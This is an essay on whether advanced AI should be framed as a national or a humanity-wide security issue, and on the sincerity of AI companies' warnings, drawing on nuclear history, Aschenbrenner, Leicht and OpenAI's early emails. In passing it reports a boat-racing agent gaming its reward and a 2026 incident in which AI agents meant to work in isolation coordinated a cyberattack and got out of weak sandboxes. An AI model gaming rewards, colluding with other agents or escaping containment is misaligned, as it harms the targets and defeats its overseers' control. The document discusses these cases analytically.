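The first and clearest failure was the plan for an international Atomic Development Authority, which a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed in early 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee wanted the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear research because mere inspectors wouldn't know enough to recognise a threat. The plan relied on openness more than on quick punishment, so it could work only if Washington and Moscow cooperated.

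Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it tougher by adding automatic punishment for violations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He also wanted to stop any country from vetoing the punishment. The United States would destroy its own bombs once the authority could prevent any other state from building one. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first.

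The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work and admit foreign inspectors while America still had its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, America would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Both governments could truthfully say they wanted to abolish the bomb, but neither would accept being the one at risk. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Truman and Baruch would not compromise.

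This fits Sears's account well. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 article that extends his argument, adds that the leaders had never agreed on the danger. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, says that Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and that Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons, which made them hard to give up. If AI follows the same path, governments will have to act before they agree on how dangerous it is.

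But the story also fits a simpler explanation, in which two hostile states could not trust each other and would have failed to agree whatever words they used. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, written soon after the events, points out that Soviet leaders saw secrecy as one of their best defences and the veto as protection against a hostile majority. If this explanation is right, rivalry caused both the nationalist talk and the failure.

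The Biological Weapons Convention is the best test Sears had, because the same two rivals reached an agreement in 1972, which suggests that rivalry doesn't always prevent one. But the two cases differ in other ways. Biological weapons added little to the power of countries that already had nuclear ones, and Richard Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969, before the treaty. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built an enormous programme, so if the treaty was a success for humanity, it was mostly a formal one. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter than Sears and find that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded.

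Ten cases that differ this much can't show that the choice of framing decides the outcome. They do show that a government that fears its rival more than the technology is unlikely to accept limits on the technology, and that such fear is common. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, reviewed the nuclear debates of 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

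Security pursued in humanity's name is not automatically benign either. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Baruch's plan shows why one might worry about the latter. Stalin saw its proposed authority, which could inspect every country and punish without a veto, as a disguised form of American power.

### Who the enemy is in *Situational Awareness*

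A critic applied Sears's scheme to Aschenbrenner's essay within weeks of its publication. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one is unambiguously about the danger that AGI poses to humanity. Word counts are crude evidence, but the passages behind them show the same emphasis. Aschenbrenner writes that the scenario that most keeps him awake is China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. He treats the explosion there as a prize that the adversary threatens to take.

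He calls his position AGI realism. It holds that governments should treat superintelligence as a national-security question, that the United States has to stay ahead, and that "we must not screw it up". The first two points are about protecting the United States. The third could include protecting humanity, but he gives it much less attention.

The goal of protecting the nation makes some measures thinkable that would otherwise seem absurd. Few governments would spend a large share of national income on a secret AI project for ordinary commercial reasons. The same goal leads people to dismiss other measures. Aschenbrenner, for example, rejects a pause as "clearly not the way" without examining it at length. The critic found his reasoning circular, because he rejects a pause on the grounds that the nation must win, and concludes that it must win partly because a pause is not an option.

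The critic also doubted that America could use a lead for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hopes. To build the lead, the government would have to convince its officials that national survival depended on being ahead, and then persuade the same officials to slow down. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since the United States began it because it feared a German bomb and carried on after the German effort had failed. In the 1950s, as He and Heeks recall, inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to plan around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed.

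Katzke and Futerman's example shows how much can depend on whom a government means to protect, even when nobody is lying and the risk estimates stay the same. The United States goes ahead with superintelligence because it prefers a 10 percent risk of losing control to a 20 percent risk that China will build one. If China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, then stopping would leave a 2 percent chance (10 percent of 20 percent) that anyone loses control. A government that cared only about humanity's survival would therefore see going ahead as five times as dangerous as stopping. It would see going ahead as safer only if China's chance of losing control were above 50 percent.

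Aschenbrenner has a good answer, though. He thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence might rule everyone and never fall. If that counts as a catastrophe for humanity too, the risk is again 20 percent for stopping and 10 percent for going ahead. One of the critic's readers similarly said that Aschenbrenner cared about national security as a means of safeguarding humanity's future. Replacing "America" with "humanity" in his essay would not necessarily change its advice. To refute him, a critic has to argue that a Chinese victory would be less bad or less likely than he thinks, or that losing control is more likely. Sears's scheme can identify options he neglected but can't show that they are better.

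The charge does not accuse Aschenbrenner of dishonesty. One reader, who was won over by his essay and then unsettled by the criticism, still thought he sincerely believed China was a bigger threat than the intelligence explosion, and had not cast China as the enemy to play down the danger from AI. The critic conceded that Aschenbrenner didn't seem to be a pure nationalist, and that he wanted American values to win because he thought everyone would benefit. His hedge fund is irrelevant to the charge because, if the critic is right, the essay would do the same harm even if he had given all his profits away.

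Another reader made the more serious objection that the critic treated the choice between nation and humanity as a choice between stories and ignored incentives. If building AGI first would bring dominance, governments will want to do so even if everyone describes AGI as a threat to humanity. The history of the atomic bomb supports this objection, since scientists argued eloquently for international control but the military reasons for keeping the bomb remained. But governments respond to incentives only if they believe the incentives exist. A president can't respond to a decisive advantage that nobody has told him about, and whether AGI would bring one is still a guess. While so little is known, persuasive writers have more influence over AGI policy than they would over policy for a weapon that already existed.

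### Whether every advance in AI must be a security matter

A second critic, writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, thought it was probably too late to keep AI out of security policy but not too late to choose which parts of it to include. The critic distinguished securing one nation from securing the world, and argued that a country that tries to dominate AI may frighten others into banding together against it and can leave its own citizens in more danger.

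The critic first challenged the assumption that better technology wins wars. In Afghanistan the United States had better technology of every kind but withdrew in 2021 after twenty years, because it was never willing to commit everything it had. Most wars are limited in this way. A technological lead would matter most in a total war with China, and avoiding that war should come before preparing to win it. Aschenbrenner could reply that with superintelligence, victory would take so little that it would be worth pursuing even in a limited war. That would be a strong reply if such systems existed, but nobody can yet say how much victory would take.

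The critic proposed that governments be more selective about which AI developments they treat as security threats. Nuclear powers distinguish large strategic weapons from small battlefield ones, which has helped them limit the danger of escalation. Governments could likewise treat only particular developments as threats, such as connecting AI to weapons, releasing dangerous models for anyone to download, or very rapid acceleration, and leave most other progress to ordinary politics. The critic thought Washington was wrong to react to R1 by worrying mainly that the model was Chinese. A rule against releasing models above a certain level of danger would have applied to American companies too, and China might have had a reason to accept it.

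This is more useful than a general warning against security talk, since nearly everyone accepts that AI bears on security. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, lists loss of control among the reasons why AI matters for national security, alongside terrorism and competition between states. Jim Mitre's testimony did the same. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, notes that national and existential security are often intertwined in the nuclear case, because a nation can't survive a catastrophe that ends civilisation. A government that fully believed this would have a selfish reason to protect humanity. But officials can accept the point in principle and still spend the money on beating China.

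### Leicht's warning against a self-fulfilling prophecy

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought both critics and advocates were assuming too much. A week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, he argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the security services had not taken over AI and might never do so, but that continuing to predict a takeover could bring it about.

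Leicht uses "securitization" differently from Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. To him, AI becomes more securitized when development or decisions move from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security establishment. The Manhattan Project is at the most securitized end of his scale, energy production is in the middle, and computers and the internet are near the other end. American visa limits on Chinese researchers can therefore be a successful securitization in the original sense even if AI remains mostly commercial on Leicht's scale.

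His evidence was that the Pentagon's AI contracts were tiny compared with its budget. He saw no sign that it was hiring leading researchers, buying large amounts of computing power or adapting its command structure to AI. When Trump presented Stargate, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits, even though it was an ideal opportunity to claim a military triumph. In China, the Communist Party seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

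Leicht also thought the government had little reason to take over. Private investors were already paying for AI, competition kept American companies advancing, and many of Trump's allies in the technology industry disliked both government control and government spending. He judged that current systems had much less military than economic value, because armed forces need far more reliable systems than offices do.

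By late 2026 that last judgement looked wrong. Hacking needed less reliability than he expected, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. Anthropic's Mythos model was worrying officials by May, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Leicht had also pointed out that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, spoke of AI mainly as a tool for analysing data. But in February 2026 Hegseth was threatening Anthropic for refusing to allow uses that included lethal autonomous weapons.

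Leicht was closer to right about ownership. Private companies still build and own the leading American models, and compliance with Trump's June order is voluntary. The U.S.-China Commission's AGI programme never began. Leicht had said only that securitization was not inevitable, and that an outside shock could overcome the obstacles. Hacking seems to have been that shock, and so far it has led to closer government attention but not a takeover.

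Leicht's explanation of how predictions of securitization can come true is still plausible. Leading companies would benefit from close ties with the government that newcomers can't match, defence contractors want contracts, and safety advocates hope that Republicans who won't regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. Others hear them talking about security and adjust their own proposals to fit. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a month earlier. But talk was probably only part of the cause, because in 2026 officials were also reacting to systems that could do real damage. They would probably have worried about Mythos even if nobody had predicted securitization.

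He was also too categorical in calling securitization irreversible. He argued correctly that secrets stay secret, defence budgets are hard to cut and favoured companies become entrenched, but governments do sometimes relax security measures. The Trump administration has relaxed chip controls, which had been the most important security measure the United States had taken against Chinese AI.

His other warnings still largely hold. If the capabilities that matter are secret, officials can dismiss outside experts' objections as uninformed and decide questions of public risk without public debate. Racing may become more frantic once militaries are competing as well as companies. After the Second World War, the scientists who wanted international control of the atomic bomb lost much of their influence and access.

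### Whether only security institutions can act fast enough

Someone who accepts all this may still think that the security services are the only part of government able to act in time. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents allowed only six to twelve months. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) argues that the American government has experience of preparing for terrorism, wars and pandemics, and could plan for sudden AI emergencies by working through scenarios. A reader of the first criticism of Aschenbrenner also thought that, with so much opposition to regulating AI, security officials might be the only people with enough influence over Republicans to get anything done.

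Speed is a strong argument for letting such people handle an emergency, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether to build AGI, which is a choice about what risks a whole society should run. Ordinary diplomacy can also be fast. American officials drafted their plan for atomic energy, presented it and got it through the UN commission within a year. The plan failed because of a lack of trust, not because diplomacy was too slow.

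Preparing for emergencies also doesn't require an enemy. Governments plan for pandemics, and they could plan for a runaway AI system in the same way, whichever country built it.

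## The reply that the safety concern is sincere

Sincerity is a defence against the charge that AI companies talk about danger for the sake of money or power. Anthropic, whose leaders say that AI could kill everyone, often faces this charge. Its defenders reply that the fear is older than the industry, that people with nothing to gain from it share it, and that it would be a strange way to advertise a product. Sincerity does not answer the separate charge that officials neglect the protection of humanity, because officials can be sincere and still neglect it.

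### A fear older than the industry

Alan Turing had no AI company to promote in 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should then expect them to take control. Tegmark quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good explained how this might happen through an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

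Some founders of today's AI companies said similar things before they had AI products to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, told an interviewer that he considered AI the number one risk for the century. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

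Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were at OpenAI in December 2016 when they published a blog post about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing video game. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that the boat ignored the finishing line and kept circling through a barrel that earned points, hitting walls and setting itself on fire. "It explains the safety problem," Amodei said at the time. The programmers wanted the boat to win the race but had rewarded it for its score. The post was about a misbehaving program, not extinction, but it shows that the two men were worried about control when OpenAI was a small nonprofit.

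A founder with no product may still have something to gain from warning about AI. Altman was about to need money and gifted researchers, and calling AI the greatest threat to humanity makes a new laboratory sound important. A company can also take up an old fear because it has become useful. Still, the history rules out the idea that AI companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. It also makes it more likely that Amodei believes what he says, since he has said something like it for ten years, while the money at stake grew from almost nothing to billions of dollars.

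### People who gain nothing from the warning

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. Bengio also warns of catastrophe, but LeCun says he is not worried about extinction at all (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*), so having won the prize doesn't show who is right. Still, Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are hard to explain as marketing for other people's products.

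Tegmark used this argument in *The Hopium Wars*. He told readers who discounted the warnings of Altman and Amodei to listen instead to academics, to whistleblowers who had put their stock options at risk, and to the companies' investors. But some of these people have conflicts of interest too. An investor gains if the next investor thinks the company's technology is immensely powerful. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three scientists Tegmark named, co-founded OpenAI and by then was running a new AI company.

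The whistleblowers are better witnesses because they were willing to give up shares in the companies they criticised. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares he already owned. (OpenAI later said that it would not take them.) Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that employees receive their first shares after six months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told her. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

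Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said that current models posed no such threat, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. An employee has little obvious to gain from saying this about his own company.

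Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and his resignation brought him an enormous audience. But writing that the company is gambling with people's lives is a poor way to raise the value of his shares. His sacrifice seems real, and it shows that he believes there is a danger, but not that he is right. His work gave him a close view of how fast models were improving, but nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence behaves, and Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgement that no experiment directly supports. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Dismisses Anthropic Exec's AI Doomsday Warning As ‘Outlandish’* cites an investor who said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Coxon's warning "deeply untrue".

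Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, raises a different objection, that the independent experts are less independent than they look. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz's fortune also supports the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Some of the same wealth therefore pays for both powerful AI and research on its dangers. This could well influence which researchers find jobs and which dangers they study. But the shared funding doesn't explain why a donor who wanted to protect an investment in Anthropic would pay people to argue for slowing the company down. It also has little bearing on Hinton, who was famous long before the foundation existed.

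### An odd thing to advertise

In April 2025, Clark drew a comparison with carmakers, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Clark imagined Ford publishing a paper on the "car as an adversary", admitting that its cars might one day start running over crowds, and describing this as a long-term research challenge. Carmakers do not announce such dangers, so nobody would take the paper for an advertisement.

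At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September 2026, Huang said that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the AI industry was about to launch products, and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). An opinion piece in ITWeb complains that the industry first asked for money on the grounds that AI would cure every disease, and now cites the dangers as another reason. A Quartz article described Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a way of positioning his company. The essay uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times, which might excite investors as much as it alarms regulators.

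The comparison with Ford fails because running people over doesn't make a car better, while the ability to break into any network makes a model valuable to armies and to people who defend networks. Warnings about what AI can do are therefore also claims about how good it is. Warnings that nobody can control it make it less appealing to customers, because a customer who hands an agent the company's files wants it to obey. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence would also be bad marketing.

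Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers sound more frightened among colleagues than in public, because they tone down their words for the press to seem sensible. If the fear were a sales pitch, they would presumably do the reverse. Coxon is only one witness, but Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

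De Agostini reports that even LeCun, who thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger in order to stay in control, calls the talk of extinction the worst marketing campaign imaginable. His two complaints are compatible if the campaign is aimed at legislators, because a warning that puts off customers could still benefit a company if it led to laws that kept competitors out. The fact that talk of extinction is bad advertising is therefore evidence against the theory that companies are selling fear to the public, but hardly against the theory of regulatory capture.

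### When a speaker's motive matters

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A man who sells fire doors may have a selfish reason to call a building unsafe, but the way to find out whether he is right is to inspect the building. Likewise, the profits of Anthropic and Nvidia do not determine whether AI is dangerous or controllable.

A company's motive matters when outsiders cannot inspect its models. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an unreleased model is dangerous. The company would issue warnings for 90 percent of dangerous models, but because warnings attract attention, it would also issue them for about 80 percent of harmless ones. Its warning should then raise the outsider's estimate only from 20 to about 22 percent. A warning from an evaluator that also flags 90 percent of dangerous models, but only 10 percent of harmless ones, should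 raise the estimate to about 69 percent.

In this example, the company's motive makes its warning nearly worthless as evidence, but the outsider is still left with about a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous. People who say that a company "would say that anyway" often conclude that the warning is false, which doesn't follow.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with very little human oversight. A senator called for tougher regulation, and LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Outsiders had to rely heavily on Anthropic's account of the attack, so it was fair to ask what the company stood to gain.

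Outsiders could learn a good deal about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without trusting OpenAI or Anthropic, because the victim disclosed it and METR investigated it. LeCun accepted that the attack had happened, but said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, had been terribly designed. The containment was poor, but his claim that the agents did what they were asked is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, since the agents were supposed to work in isolation and organised the attack together. This disagreement is about evidence, and people can assess it without knowing LeCun's or Amodei's motives.

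Motive also matters when a speaker asks for power. Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on an antitrust exemption and outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership in which it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Zhou reports that each side expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years. Amodei might be right about the danger and still be the wrong person to choose or pay the inspectors. Good intentions aren't enough for that role, because he could change his mind or lose his job.

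### The accusation that "safety" is the cover

The AI Now Institute says companies hide behind national security, while David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of hiding behind safety. On 13 October 2025 Clark published the essay that recalls the burning boat. In it he compared humanity to a child who turns on the light expecting a pile of clothes and sees a real creature. He said he was optimistic about the technology but also "deeply afraid", and urged the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. Sacks answered the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

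Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California bill Anthropic had supported, required only the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

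This answers the charge about startups well. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, fourteen times the threshold, so the bill burdened Anthropic but not its small competitors. It answers the general charge of capture less well, because a company can also benefit from rules that slow down other large companies, or startups that grow large enough to threaten it. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Amodei has continued to ask that rules spare smaller companies, and Lawfare notes that he repeatedly stresses this in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

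Sacks had accused Amodei of using safety as a cover for business, and Amodei replied partly by appealing to national security. In his statement, he mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, praised Trump's AI plan, and argued that the real risk to American leadership was the sale of chips to China, not a state law.

Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman agreed. "Go ahead," he wrote, arguing that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reproduces most of the post. Sacks told them to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He said that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims and that customers were already avoiding models that behaved unpredictably. If they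 refused to slow down without new regulation, he wrote, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks is right that a company can want to slow down for selfish reasons, and his point about customers is one of the more hopeful in the dispute. But his test of sincerity is poor, because a company that sincerely fears AI and thinks its rivals are more reckless has a reason not to slow down alone. Sacks has made a similar argument about countries. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he said in a CBS interview that China would race ahead if America paused all development.

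### LeCun and Huang

LeCun has offered several explanations of Amodei that do not fit together well. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that LeCun, while still at Meta, called Amodei a "doomer" who nevertheless kept working on AGI. To LeCun, this meant either that Amodei was dishonest or morally corrupt, or that he had a "huge superiority complex" and thought only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI. In autumn 2026 LeCun told *Fortune* that Amodei was completely deluded. On 22 November he wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the risks ever since GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to get open models banned and keep control for himself. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reproduces the post.

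If LeCun is right in *Fortune* that Amodei is deluded, then Amodei is sincere, because a deluded man believes what he says. The charge about open models can still hold, since people who sincerely think that only they are careful may sincerely want to stay in charge. Amodei had answered that charge in July 2026, saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that such models were a public good if they lacked dangerous capabilities. In 2023 he had told senators that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, it can no longer control what happens. He does not want to ban open models as such, but LeCun's worry is reasonable, because a rule against dangerous ones could in time cover all the best of them. Whether the rule would be justified depends on how dangerous the models are.

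Huang told CBS that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030, and he opposes new regulations (The Business Times, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end*). In an October interview, he said that AI was "completely in our control" and that better containment would have prevented the recent incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*). He could not see why anyone would advance a technology that they expected to end civilisation, and said that if they believed that, "they really ought to stop working on it".

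Each of these accusers also has a stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, LeCun has a new company built on a rival approach to AI, and Huang sells more chips if the industry grows without restrictions. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine optimist about technology. That seems a fair way to judge Huang, and it would be inconsistent not to judge Amodei the same way. Critics of both "security" and "safety" arguments cite the speaker's profits as proof that the argument is a cover, so we can't use profits to decide who is right.

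### "Safer if we build it first"

Sacks and Huang ask why anyone would build something they think might kill everyone. The builders can sincerely fear this and still go ahead, because they think someone will build it anyway and that they would be more careful than the alternative builder. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show competitors that safeguards are affordable, and have some influence on the law.

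The idea has a long history. Good warned in a 1965 essay about keeping an ultraintelligent machine docile, but he opened the essay by saying that humanity's survival depends on building one early. In May 2015 Altman told Elon Musk, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They started OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Coxon says that people there understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

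For someone who thinks this way, concern about AI's dangers doesn't conflict with ambition. The greater the danger, the more important they believe it is that the right people win, and winning also brings wealth and fame. Sincere believers would therefore behave much like ambitious cynics for a long time, which is one reason the argument about motives remains unresolved.

The belief is right only if a careful company's entry into the race lowers the risk of catastrophe more than the added competition raises it. Suppose that risk is 20 percent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 12 percent if a careful one does. A careful company that enters with a one in four chance of winning lowers the overall risk to 18 percent. But if its entry makes every company hurry and adds three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk is 21 percent, higher than if it had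 stayed out.

Nobody can measure these numbers, and the people who estimate them are the ones who want to build advanced AI. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, but at most one of them is right. Each founding also added a competitor, as OpenAI joined Google in the race and Anthropic then joined them both.

Some critics find sincere fear more worrying than cynicism. If executives were only pretending to be afraid, the danger would probably be smaller than they say, and fines or lawsuits could restrain them. Sacks's appeal to liability should work on someone who mainly wants to make money, but it is less likely to sway someone who thinks that stopping would leave the future to a reckless rival, because that person will treat each new sign of danger as another reason to be first. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its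 competitors. But he said he had sometimes noticed what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead, and he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

Sincerity counts for something. A person who races only because others are racing should welcome a slowdown that binds everyone, while a cynic has no reason to want one. Amodei has asked for such a slowdown, although on terms that keep America ahead of China. Coxon goes further, suggesting a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He doesn't doubt his former colleagues' sincerity, but he objects that they are taking a gamble on behalf of everyone else, and that nobody should launch it "from a private company's Slack".

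## What the companies' conduct shows about their motives

Coxon is convinced that his former colleagues are sincere, but outsiders can judge only by the companies' words and conduct. An executive who cared only about money could give the same speech about danger as one who was worried about it. Conduct is better evidence when it requires the company to give something up, because people are less willing to make sacrifices for a belief they don't hold.

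### How much an act can reveal

Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a company's leaders sincerely fear advanced AI or talk about danger for strategic reasons. She then watches the company do three things. For each one, she estimates how likely a sincere company would be to do it and how likely a strategic one would be, then multiplies her odds of sincerity by the ratio of the first estimate to the second. The numbers are only an illustration.

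| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public about AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Refuses a valuable contract on principle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Drops a safety pledge under competition | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

The warning hardly changes her odds, because almost any company would give it. The refusal multiplies them by four, and the dropped pledge halves them.

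A rival explanation of an act is a reason why a strategic company would do it too. If refusing the contract would also please customers, a strategic company might refuse it 30 percent of the time instead of 10. The refusal then raises her estimate only to 0.60, and the dropped pledge lowers it to 0.43. A friend who has seen the same conduct but accepts the figures in the table ends up above 0.5, because the two disagree about that one number.

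Fear of AGI can itself make a company want to control it, so the example is too simple in treating sincerity and strategy as opposites. Signs of ambition are therefore stronger evidence that a company lacks modesty than that it is lying about its fears.

### The emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

Emails between colleagues are better evidence of motive than speeches because their writers weren't trying to persuade politicians, though people bargaining over a company also have reasons to exaggerate. A large set of OpenAI's early emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. OpenAI (2024) published many of them in its own defence, so the selection favours its side.

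Some of the emails look sincere. In November 2015, before OpenAI had been announced and had a public to reassure, Altman told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had realised that building AGI would cost billions of dollars. On 12 July Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher there, wrote that the organisation needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to a new chip design. He thought that with enough money they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The next day Greg Brockman reported that Musk no longer thought a nonprofit was necessarily the right structure, and said that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk.

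Eight days later, Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and added, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company doing AI research and hardware, and finally a "Government project" at a date he marked with question marks. He suggested this seven years before the U.S.-China Commission proposed a state AGI programme.

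The fear of Chinese theft was probably real, since nobody in that exchange needed persuading about a policy. But it was also convenient, because it was "another" reason for a change the founders already wanted, and it came up after they had started moving toward that decision.

The founders then fell out over who would be in charge. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, complete control and to be chief executive. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* reports that Sutskever objected in September that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He thought OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk himself had written in April 2016, in reply to a New York Times columnist's query, that no one company or person should control AI.

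Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, they told him they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" and complained that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed.

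These emails are good evidence that some of the founders wanted power, or at least that their closest colleagues thought so. They are also evidence against the theory that AGI was just a marketing slogan. People quarrel over shares in any promising company, but it would be odd for Sutskever to warn his partners privately about a dictatorship based on AGI if he thought AGI was only a slogan.

### What the trial added

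The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He also said that Musk wanted his own children to inherit control. Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His court filing quoted Brockman's private diary to argue that the other founders had secret plans of their own. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accused Musk of using the nonprofit for his businesses, for example by having its researchers help fix Tesla's self-driving software.

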